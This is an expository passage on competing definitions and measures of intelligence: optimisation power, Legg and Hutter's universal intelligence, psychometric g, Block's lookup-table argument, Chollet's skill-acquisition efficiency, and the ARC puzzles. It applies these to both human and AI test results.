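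A reader of Yudkowsky's posts raised a different difficulty. Two tasks each require ten million bits of output. In one, all the bits must be the same. In the other, they must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Only two strings pass the first test, so it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, and the song takes fewer because there are many pleasant songs. Yet a few lines of code can do the first task. Yudkowsky replied that it looks easy to us because we see the short program at once. An agent that tried strings at random, and learned only whether each had passed or failed, would find a song sooner. That is true, but it means the bits measure how rare a good result is, which may have little to do with how much thought it takes to find one.

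### Calculation, luck and wealth

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because it depends on the complexity of each environment. To measure that complexity, one would have to find the shortest program that describes the environment, but nobody can tell whether some of the shorter candidates will ever finish running. Yudkowsky admits that optimisation power is also impossible to calculate exactly for most real problems.

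Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians define for an infinite sequence as the absence of any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, but if we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They propose to estimate intelligence by generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments the programs describe, and giving shorter programs more weight. Another option is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Their reply is a fair defence of the definition's exactness, but it doesn't make the definition more fruitful until someone builds a good test, and the tester will still have to choose a machine.

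Success can also come from luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's stories, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but this time the man will shoot anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible player more intelligent. Their formula ranks the players the same way because it gives more weight to games that are easier to describe, and a game that always pays for yes is easier to describe than one with an exception at the thirteenth note. Optimisation power doesn't correct for luck when it measures a single result. Someone who tosses ten coins and gets ten heads scores 10 bits, and only repeated trials would show that she was lucky.

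An early commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely things. Another reader replied that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the work of clever engineers. But someone who inherited their money can buy the phone too, so the purchase doesn't show that the buyer is intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this problem by putting every agent in the same environments with the same resources.

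A huge table that stored the right response to every situation could score as well as a clever algorithm. Legg and Hutter say they don't care what resources an agent uses internally, because what matters to them is how well it performs. But the computer scientist François Chollet objects to measuring skill without considering how the agent acquired it.

To account for resources, Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson told him that this made little sense. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the minds need not be equally well designed. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.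 This is enough for many comparisons, but it cannot rank a fast machine with a huge memory against a slow one with a small memory unless one of them can do the other's work with the other's resources.

### Rewards and what agents want

Legg and Hutter express every goal as a single number because that is the simplest signal they could find. They think almost any game, challenge or test fits this form. But many people want several things at once. A nurse may want to help her patients, spend time with her children and be honest with both. To express all this as one reward, someone has to decide how many evenings at home are worth one patient's recovery, and the nurse may have no such number in mind.

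The usual answer is that a person reveals the rate at which she trades one aim for another whenever she accepts or refuses an extra shift, and that an agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it were maximising a single number. This is reasonable for agents whose choices are that consistent, but it works less well for someone who thinks that neither of two careers is better and that they aren't equally good either. We can still say that she has done better if she gains on one of her aims and loses on none, but if she gains on one and loses on another, we have no single number for judging whether she has done better overall.

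Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rewards don't come from the universe itself. A reward is an interpretation of what has happened, like the pain of touching something hot, and in people it arises inside the agent. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They can't let the agent control its own reward, because a perfect agent would then just set it to the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. So, for convenience, they treat the reward as coming from the environment.

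As a result, the formula measures how well an agent pursues rewards, whether or not it wants them. Leike and Hutter observe that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, since an agent has to understand an environment equally well to avoid every reward in it. An agent that deliberately avoided every reward would be highly intelligent, but the formula would rank it below one that acted at random. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't have this problem because it uses the agent's own preferences.

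### The two cases

Scores under Legg and Hutter's formula don't depend on what the rewards are for. An environment that rewards curing a patient counts the same as an equally complex one that rewards poisoning a patient without being caught. The poisoner's success therefore counts like any other agent's. One murder adds almost nothing to his total, but his ability to study, plan and anticipate other people would earn him rewards in many other environments. He also does well on Yudkowsky's measure, because only a small share of the ways things could have gone would leave him with the money and free of suspicion. Both measures fit the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

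A doctor who knows as much about poisons as the poisoner does, but would never use one on a patient, gets no reward in an environment that rewards only murder. If the two are equally able in every other environment, the formula ranks her below him. Hardly anyone would say that her conscience makes her less intelligent, and this is a good reason to measure agents by their own goals. By that measure, the doctor succeeds when her patient survives.

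How we judge the fishing community depends on the period over which we count the reward. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) compare an agent that always acts at random with one that earns nothing for 100 rounds, earns the maximum until round 5,000, and then acts at random. The random agent is ahead at first, the other agent later overtakes it, and in the very long run they are equally successful.

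Suppose fishing hard brings in 10 units a year for twenty years and then nothing, while fishing with restraint brings in 7 units a year indefinitely. After twelve years, hard fishing has brought in 120 units and restraint 84. After thirty years, the totals are 200 and 210. Researchers often handle such comparisons by discounting, which means multiplying each reward by a factor for every year of delay. The weighted average for restraint is 7 units a year whatever the factor, while the average for hard fishing is about 8.8 with a factor of 0.90 and about 6.4 with a factor of 0.95.

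Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to contain a number that anyone could adjust in this way, so they limited the total reward in each environment to 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards count. The formula covers seas where early catches matter most and seas where later ones do. A community that always fished hard would do well in some and badly in others, while a more intelligent one would find out which kind it was in. The community in this example wanted to go on living by the sea, so later catches mattered a great deal.

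However, the reward that counts is the one the community could expect. As under Wang's definition, the community's mistake therefore began when the evidence changed, not when the stock collapsed. Before the evidence changed, the community was in much the same position as the player who says yes to the thirteenth note.

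## Intelligence as what mental tests measure in common

Legg and Hutter had to choose in advance how much each environment counts. Psychologists who give many different tests to the same people can instead derive the weights from the scores, which show which tests correlate. On this approach, intelligence is whatever the tests have in common.

When Edwin Boring said that intelligence is what the tests test, he meant it as a starting point, though it sounds circular. He began *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* by observing that people differ widely in their scores on a mental test, can't change their scores much however hard they try, and fall in roughly the same order on a second test. Boring thought psychologists should at first say only that people have a capacity to do well on these tests, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He wished they had picked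 a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

Boring had reason to be careful, because the United States Army had tested its recruits during the First World War and the public was alarmed to hear that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring replied that this was true only of tested intelligence, and that skill and knowledge presumably go on growing through adulthood. The journalist Walter Lippmann had already warned, in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), that people mistake a test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. We have learned to measure length separately from an object's other properties, but Boring admitted that nobody had isolated intelligence in this way, because every test also draws on some special ability, such as arithmetic.

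The slogan leaves open which tests are intelligence tests. Boring used correlations to decide. For instance, he wouldn't count a maze as a test of an animal's intelligence until someone had shown that success in it correlated with success in other tests. He was therefore defining intelligence as the factor common to the tests, not as success in any one of them.

### One factor from three tests

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many later studies have confirmed this. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The result could have been different, since people who spend their time on words might have turned out to be worse with shapes.

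Spearman proposed that each test draws on a general factor, g, and on something peculiar to that test:

score = loading × g + remainder

Scores and g are in standard units here, so a test's loading is its correlation with g. If the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, pattern completion and mental arithmetic. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with patterns and 0.48 with arithmetic, and patterns correlate 0.42 with arithmetic. Nobody can observe g, but if we call the three loadings a, b and c, we know that ab = 0.56, ac = 0.48 and bc = 0.42. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a:

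a² = (ab × ac) / bc = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives 0.7 for patterns and 0.6 for arithmetic.

The squares of the loadings show how much of the variation in each test goes with g: 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average. In real studies of people the figure is usually 40 to 50 per cent. (Boring thought that a correlation of 60 per cent meant that a capacity was 60 per cent intelligence, but he should have squared it.)

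Three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so the good fit isn't evidence for Spearman's theory. A fourth test could prove the theory wrong. If a test of number series has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with patterns and 0.30 with arithmetic. If it correlates 0.50 with arithmetic instead, those two tests must share something besides g, presumably skill with numbers.

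There is good evidence that g isn't peculiar to one set of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites a study in which the general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. However, psychologists who build such sets tend to have similar ideas about what to include.

A more basic limitation is that g describes differences between people. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no correlations and no g, even if they were all brilliant. The factor can help rank the members of a group, but it doesn't explain what makes any of them intelligent.

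### Fluid and crystallized ability

Skill with numbers is broader than a single test but narrower than g. Psychologists have found many abilities of this kind, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges them in three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and over 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include short-term memory, visual processing, reading and writing, smell, and touch. Induction, or finding the rule behind some examples, is a narrow ability. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), this theory has been adopted in nearly all major IQ tests over the past three decades.

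Two of the broad abilities matter most for defining intelligence. Fluid ability is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as those in Raven's matrices. Crystallized ability, which the theory now calls comprehension-knowledge, is the ability to understand and communicate the knowledge that a culture values. Vocabulary tests are a standard measure of it. A person relies mainly on fluid ability to work out what a strange tool is for, and mainly on crystallized ability to recognise the tool and explain its use.

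These two abilities roughly match the two halves of the popular definition of intelligence as skill in solving problems and using information. On this theory the halves are distinct, though people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and neither is the whole of intelligence. The theory also explains why a vocabulary question belongs in an intelligence test even though it isn't a novel problem: the question measures crystallized ability, and through that provides evidence about g.

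A single score hides differences between people's abilities. Two people can both have an IQ of 100 even if one reasons well but knows little and the other knows a lot but reasons poorly. Thurstone and Howard Gardner complained that g obscures more informative underlying abilities.

### The mainstream statement

The nearest thing to an official definition comes from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted for the *Wall Street Journal* and fifty-two experts signed. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) calls intelligence "a very general mental capability". It describes a broad capability for understanding our surroundings, for "catching on" or "figuring out" what to do, and not just book learning or skill at taking tests.

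The signatories therefore disagreed with Boring's starting point. They held that tests measure intelligence well but that intelligence is something other than test performance.

Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement. Of the 100 who replied by the deadline, 52 signed and 48 declined. Only seven of those who declined said that the statement didn't represent the mainstream, and four rejected the concept of general intelligence. The invited researchers couldn't revise the wording, so those who signed might not have chosen this definition themselves. The statement appeared during the controversy over the book *The Bell Curve* and also suggested that genes might partly explain differences in average scores between racial groups. Mainstream scientists now consider that view discredited, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

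### What the scores predict

The best argument for defining intelligence by tests is that the scores predict many other things. According to Gottfredson's statement, IQ is very strongly related to success in education and military training, moderately to social competence, and modestly to obeying the law. A high score is also more useful the more complex the work is. It is generally necessary in management and the professions, a considerable advantage in clerical and police work, and less of an advantage in unskilled jobs.

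The link between test scores and job performance is hard to measure because an employer can observe only the people it hired. If a firm hires only the top tenth of applicants on a test, their scores hardly differ, so the scores can't explain much of the difference in their performance, even if the test would have predicted performance very well among all the applicants. Researchers correct for this by adjusting the correlation upwards. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and his colleagues argued that many earlier adjustments had been too large, and their estimate of the correlation was considerably lower than the one psychologists had quoted for decades. Test scores still predict job performance, but the statement's claim that intelligence is often the most important influence on it now looks too strong.

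Boring tried to explain exceptions such as the competent army surgeons who did badly on the army's tests. He compared intelligence to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time, and he compared a special ability to a machine that uses the power. On this view, the surgeons had as much skill as their colleagues but had taken longer to acquire it. If Boring was right, test scores should be better at predicting how fast people learn a job than how well they do it after twenty years.

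Carnap wanted a scientific concept to be fruitful, and g meets that criterion better than any of the definitions based on problems, information, adaptation or goals, because it has led to more general findings about people. But predicting outcomes doesn't by itself show that the tests measure intelligence. Parents' income also predicts how well children do at school, and it isn't the children's intelligence.

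### Cause or summary

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a hypothetical single capacity that causes the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy, Jensen as speed or efficiency in the nervous system, and others have identified it with a particular network in the brain.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests would be enough to produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that there is a single cause. For example, three tests could draw on three unrelated mental processes. A reading test draws equally on the first and second, an arithmetic test on the second and third, and a shapes test on the first and third. Any two tests share one of the two processes each draws on, so every correlation is 0.5. The earlier calculation then gives (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, and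 a loading of about 0.71 for each test. One factor fits perfectly and accounts for half the variation, even though no process is involved in all three tests.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a related idea, process overlap theory, in 2016. They argue that different tests use overlapping sets of processes, and that the processes that control attention belong to many of these sets.

Mutualism, a theory Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. Reading well helps a child learn more from a mathematics book, and being good at mathematics helps her follow more of what she reads. Suppose that children's early talents for reading and mathematics are unrelated and vary equally, and that each ability later grows by half the size of the child's early talent for the other. The two abilities will then correlate 0.8.

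In both theories g is a summary, like a consumer price index, which rises when prices rise but doesn't make them rise. Factor analysis can't show whether g is a summary or a cause, because a loading "records association in a fitted model, not an internal mechanism" (*When benchmark inferences do not compose*, 2026).

The dispute over g affects whether intelligence should be defined as a skill. If g is a cause, skill in solving problems is an effect of intelligence and evidence for it, so defining intelligence as skill confuses the effect with its cause. If g is only a summary, the skills result from many smaller processes, and intelligence is more like physical fitness. Runners tend to be stronger than people who never exercise, and it makes sense to call one person fitter than another, but fitness isn't a further thing that makes people run fast and lift weights. A definition in terms of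 skill suits this second view quite well, provided that it refers to a whole range of skills. The evidence so far doesn't rule out either view, so the existence of g is a poor reason to reject such a definition.

### Machines

Chen complains that the media rate AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams while ignoring the differences between machines and people. Researchers have tried two different ways of using psychologists' methods more carefully.

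One approach is to use the list of human abilities as a checklist. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, scored each out of 10, and tested OpenAI's language models GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

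| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer systems have overtaken both models, but their results show that the method can reveal uneven abilities. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for every domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* goes further and argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. An ordinary average gives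 GPT-5 57 per cent, but a geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives it zero because one of the scores is zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for its precise standard of comparison, but says it doesn't specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough. A more serious problem is that the domains come from studies of how people differ. GPT-5 partly made up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading very long texts. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides a weakness, while Legg and Hutter would consider only how well it works. The checklist is a reasonable measure of how closely a machine matches a capable person, but a machine could be highly intelligent in some other way and still score badly.

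The other approach is to treat AI systems as test-takers and look for a common factor in their scores. Gignac and Szodorai use "artificial general intelligence" to mean the variation that AI systems' scores share across tasks, not a level of ability. Even a group of weak programs would show it if the programs that did best on one task also did best on the rest.

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, both well above the human figures. The tests may explain part of the difference. They were much longer than people could sit through, which made them more reliable, and none covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in people, but their model of that hierarchy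 gave no interpretable result.

Later studies have also found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026 and found that the leading component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores on twelve tests across 96 configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings.

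Much of the common factor among AI systems may reflect progress over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer AI systems similarly tend to beat older ones at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the differences between systems on the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from about 75 to 60 per cent. Krakauer made a similar correction on a smaller set of models, and the leading component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The common factor is therefore weaker than it looks, but it remains after the correction.

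It may not be stable either. Krakauer found that the leading component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so this is at most a hint. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single number predicts most scores well, but it also describes a second component, which separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

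These studies show that some AI systems, like some people, can do better than others across many kinds of test. They don't show that the differences have the same cause in both, just as the correlations among people's test scores don't show that g is a single cause. Gignac and Szodorai suspect that the models' scores reflect achievement more than intelligence, since the questions may not have been new to the models.

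### The two cases

If the poisoner took an intelligence test the week before he decided to kill and again the week after, we should expect much the same score. The fifty-two signatories stated that the tests don't measure character, and that research on intelligence "can never determine our goals". The poisoner's crime is hardly evidence of his intelligence either way, since it is a single performance under conditions nobody else faced. If a rival with a higher score bungled a similar murder and went to prison, the rival would still be more intelligent by this definition. That is odd if intelligence is skill in solving real problems, but less odd if the successful poisoner was partly lucky.

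In the fishery case, every member of the community might have an IQ of 130, and the stock would still collapse. IQ tests don't cover what a crew would do if its neighbours were going to catch any fish it spared. The members' average score would be the same whether they agreed on a catch limit or fished until nothing was left, so it can't measure how intelligently the community acts as a whole.

A psychologist could test for a general factor among communities by giving many of them the same set of joint tasks and checking whether those that did well on one tended to do well on the others. Even if such a factor existed, a community could score well on it and still ruin its fishery, unless communities that did well on the other tasks also tended to look after shared resources.

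## Whether skill is enough, or how it was acquired matters

A mental test records a person's answers but not how she reached them. Suppose two students get full marks in a geometry exam. One worked out every proof, while the other had found the paper a week earlier and memorised the answers without understanding them. Most people would take only the first student's marks as a sign of intelligence.

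Someone who thinks only results matter can explain this by pointing out that the second student would fail if the questions changed, so the two students don't have the same skill. But suppose the second student had memorised the answers to every paper the school could ever set. No exam could then tell them apart. They are equally intelligent if intelligence is skill in solving problems, but they may not be if it also depends on how a person comes by her answers.

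### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block used a case like this to argue that no definition based only on what an agent can do is adequate. He started from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too unreliable to settle what intelligence is, so he revised the definition to leave out the judge. A system has conversational intelligence, on this version, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Because only the capacity is required, intelligent people who are paralysed or would rather not talk still meet the definition.

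Block then described a machine that has this capacity:

1. In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A very large team with a very large grant could in principle list them all. To keep the replies in character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
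3. The machine stores the list. When someone types a remark, it finds the strings that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
4. When the person answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this for an hour.

Block's machine always replies sensibly, so it is intelligent by the definition. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the credit for any good joke it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

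Still, an intelligent being doesn't have to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work quite differently, and he considers it chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His machine is unintelligent because it does almost nothing except search a list. It would be just as unintelligent if the list had arisen by cosmic accident, without any clever programmers.

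One might object that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second in one game and first in the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learns this will stop taking his play as evidence of his intelligence, and they don't need a new meaning of the word to do that.

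### Whether the machine could exist

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block quotes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to consider, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block answers that the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. He also thinks the machine may be less far-fetched than it looks. The programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree, recording each shared opening only once, and could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine also only needs to match ordinary people, who misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject. But Block admits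 that such tricks only postpone the point where the list becomes too large.

Block's answer works well against someone analysing the everyday concept of intelligence, but less well against someone offering an explication in Carnap's sense. An explication may give odd results in far-fetched cases if scientists find it useful. Block anticipated this objection and replied that nobody had given the slightest reason to expect the conversational definition to be useful. That reply is harder to make against definitions based on test performance, because psychologists have used test scores to predict a good deal.

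The size of the list also gives a practical argument to people who judge intelligence by results. No list could cover every conversation, so anything that can talk sensibly about whatever comes up must have a compact method that covers many cases. Success over a wide enough range is therefore strong evidence that an agent has such a method, even though success and the method are not the same thing.

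As a compromise, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested requiring that an agent also avoid an exponential explosion of search, where each extra step in a task multiplies the work. Newell and Simon had thought avoiding such explosions was the main task of intelligence. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the agent. He also thought the condition was hard to state. If an agent must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our tasks are perhaps just short enough for us to manage. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might qualify.

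*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One difference from human behaviour is that the machine has nothing more to say once its stored strings run out. Block replies that people also run out of things to say, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred.

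Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, which is different from being more intelligent than someone else. He doesn't claim that when two people have the same skill, the one who acquired it faster is more intelligent.

The argument also counts against some definitions more than others. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a huge table of responses can score highly. Witmer's definition and Gignac and Szodorai's avoid this because they require new problems, and no question is new to Block's machine, which has a ready answer to everything. These two definitions therefore already make an agent's intelligence depend partly on where its answers came from.

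### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, even in systems that don't rely on stored answers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He argues that developers can "buy" skill, in the words of ARC Prize, an organisation that promotes his approach. To make a program good at a board game, a company can build in expert strategies or have it practise for millions of games. The program's skill then reflects how much help it had and doesn't show how well it would cope with a game its makers never thought of.

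The definition has four parts:

- The scope is the set of tasks on which we are judging the system. A system can learn efficiently in one scope and badly in another.
- Priors are what the system knows before it starts to learn, whether from evolution or from a programmer.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system met in training. It is low if the test questions are nearly copies of the training examples.

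*ARCLE* (2024), a paper about training programs on puzzles that Chollet designed, gives his formula for combining them. In simpler symbols, it is

I = average over the tasks in the scope of [ w × Σ p(C) × G / (B + E) ]

Here w is a weight for the task at a chosen level of skill, which lets some tasks count more than others. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. G is the generalisation difficulty, B is the built-in knowledge and E is the experience. A system therefore scores highly if it starts with little knowledge, sees little data and still reaches the required skill on tasks that go well beyond its training.

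Suppose three systems get the same score on a test. System A trained on 10 examples and system B on 10,000, and both started with built-in knowledge worth 10 examples. System C also trained on 10 examples, but its programmers had given it knowledge worth 10,000. Each system had only one possible curriculum, and the test has a weight of 1. The test requires less generalization from B, because some of its many training examples are likely to resemble the test questions.

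| System | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| B | 10 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| C | 10,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.00008 |

System A is about 2,000 times as efficient as B, although their test scores are equal. A's smaller amount of experience accounts for a factor of about 500, and the greater difficulty for a factor of four. If we had counted only training examples, C would have looked as good as A. The formula adds built-in knowledge to experience, so a programmer can't improve a system's score just by moving information from one to the other.

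In the example, every training item counts as one unit of experience, but Chollet counts only relevant information that is new to the system. By his measure, ten thousand near-copies of one item would add little experience beyond the first.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. Chollet measures built-in knowledge, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. The same problem applies to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)* is sceptical about whether generalisation can be measured at all. The formula is still a useful guide to what a fair comparison has to take into account.

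Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many mental abilities, and that psychologists give it a fairly small place. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, learning efficiency is how much time and effort a person needs to store new information, such as the names that go with a set of faces. Seeing quickly which of two lines is longer hardly depends on learning, yet the less time people need for this, the stronger their more complex abilities tend to be (a correlation of about −0.50).

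This objection is weak because Chollet doesn't use "acquiring a skill" to mean only memorising. He includes working out a rule from a few examples, which psychologists would call fluid reasoning. His generalisation difficulty also serves much the same purpose as Gignac and Szodorai's requirement of novelty. The main difference is that they ask whether a problem is new to the agent, while he asks how far the agent had to go beyond what it already knew. His question is better for comparing two agents that have both seen something similar before, but theirs is easier to answer.

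### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai give separate names to the abilities that Chollet's formula distinguishes numerically. They define intelligence as a broad capacity that gives a person the potential to do well in many fields. Achievement is how far that potential has been realised in one field through instruction or practice. Expertise is the mastery of a large, organised body of knowledge after long practice, leading to exceptionally good performance. A law graduate who passes the bar examination has shown achievement, but the examination isn't an intelligence test, because candidates have studied the material.

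An ordinary adult can repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it once. Two college students practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. A tester who took these results at face value would think the students had extraordinary minds. But other research found that practice with digits didn't help people remember letters, and that practice with digits on a screen didn't even help them remember digits they heard.

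Practice has a milder effect on Raven's matrices. In one study, people took the same 36-question test three times, about 45 days apart, and got roughly two more questions right each time. Later research suggests they got used to the format and improved their test-taking strategy but didn't get better at reasoning. Psychologists therefore restrict access to many intelligence tests.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have often done the opposite. Gignac and Szodorai describe programs that train on problems of the same type as Raven's matrices, and they cite a complaint that the sixty questions in one version of the test are too few for training. Test questions may also end up in a language model's training data by accident, even when its developers try to keep them out. The model's score may then reflect memory, like that of the student who found the exam paper.

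Built-in methods raise the same difficulty. A person who takes the Tower of Hanoi test gets no advice on how to plan her moves. A program called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver can also solve the puzzle, but its programmers gave it methods in advance for approaching and organising such problems. Gignac and Szodorai think the program's success is closer to achievement than to intelligence. In 2024 they concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for their intelligence was questionable.

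Their distinction is useful, but it is less clear in practice than in their definitions. Scores on intelligence tests and school achievement tests overlap substantially, though they share less than half their variation. They also accept evidence that schooling may raise intelligence to some degree. A girl who learns in science class to check her assumptions has achieved something in science, but she will also do better on problems that no teacher has shown her.

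### Puzzles built to resist memorisation

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to compare people and machines more fairly. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. For example, a grey cell on the left might make the row red.

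The puzzles don't require specialised knowledge. Chollet based them on knowledge he considered close to what people are born with, including elementary geometry and counting. Since every task has its own rule, remembering the answer to one shouldn't help much with another. In a large study of human performance, people still gave at least one wrong answer for 374 of the 400 tasks in the public training set.

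For several years the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were very hard for the best AI systems. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports that recent models have nearly mastered them. The three commercial models tested got 84 to 89 per cent of the answers right on the public training set. However, at least one of those models had reportedly trained on these tasks, and the others probably had similar exposure.

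Beger and Mitchell's team therefore checked whether the models could use the rules in other ways. For each task, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks the rule
- start from an answer and find a grid that would lead to it.

The three commercial models and two others passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the tasks. On fifty new tasks the researchers made by hand, the figure was 1 to 8 per cent.

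Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 80 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33 per cent of the time. The new tasks were also harder than the old ones, so memorisation of the old tasks can't fully explain the drop between the two sets. And the researchers didn't give all five tests to ordinary people, who might have failed some too. They checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new task in its standard form.

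Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for the rule but gave a wrong answer on another test of the same task. If it had been applying its own rule consistently, the program would have led to the same wrong answer, but on the public tasks it did so only 21 per cent of the time. A person who stated a rule correctly and then ignored it so often would seem not to have fully grasped it. But some of this may be plain unreliability. In a small experiment with one model, five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for five tests of the same kind.

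Harder puzzles followed in ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and ARC-AGI-3 (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, so the solver has to learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it. A solver would be unlikely to succeed there by relying on stored answers.

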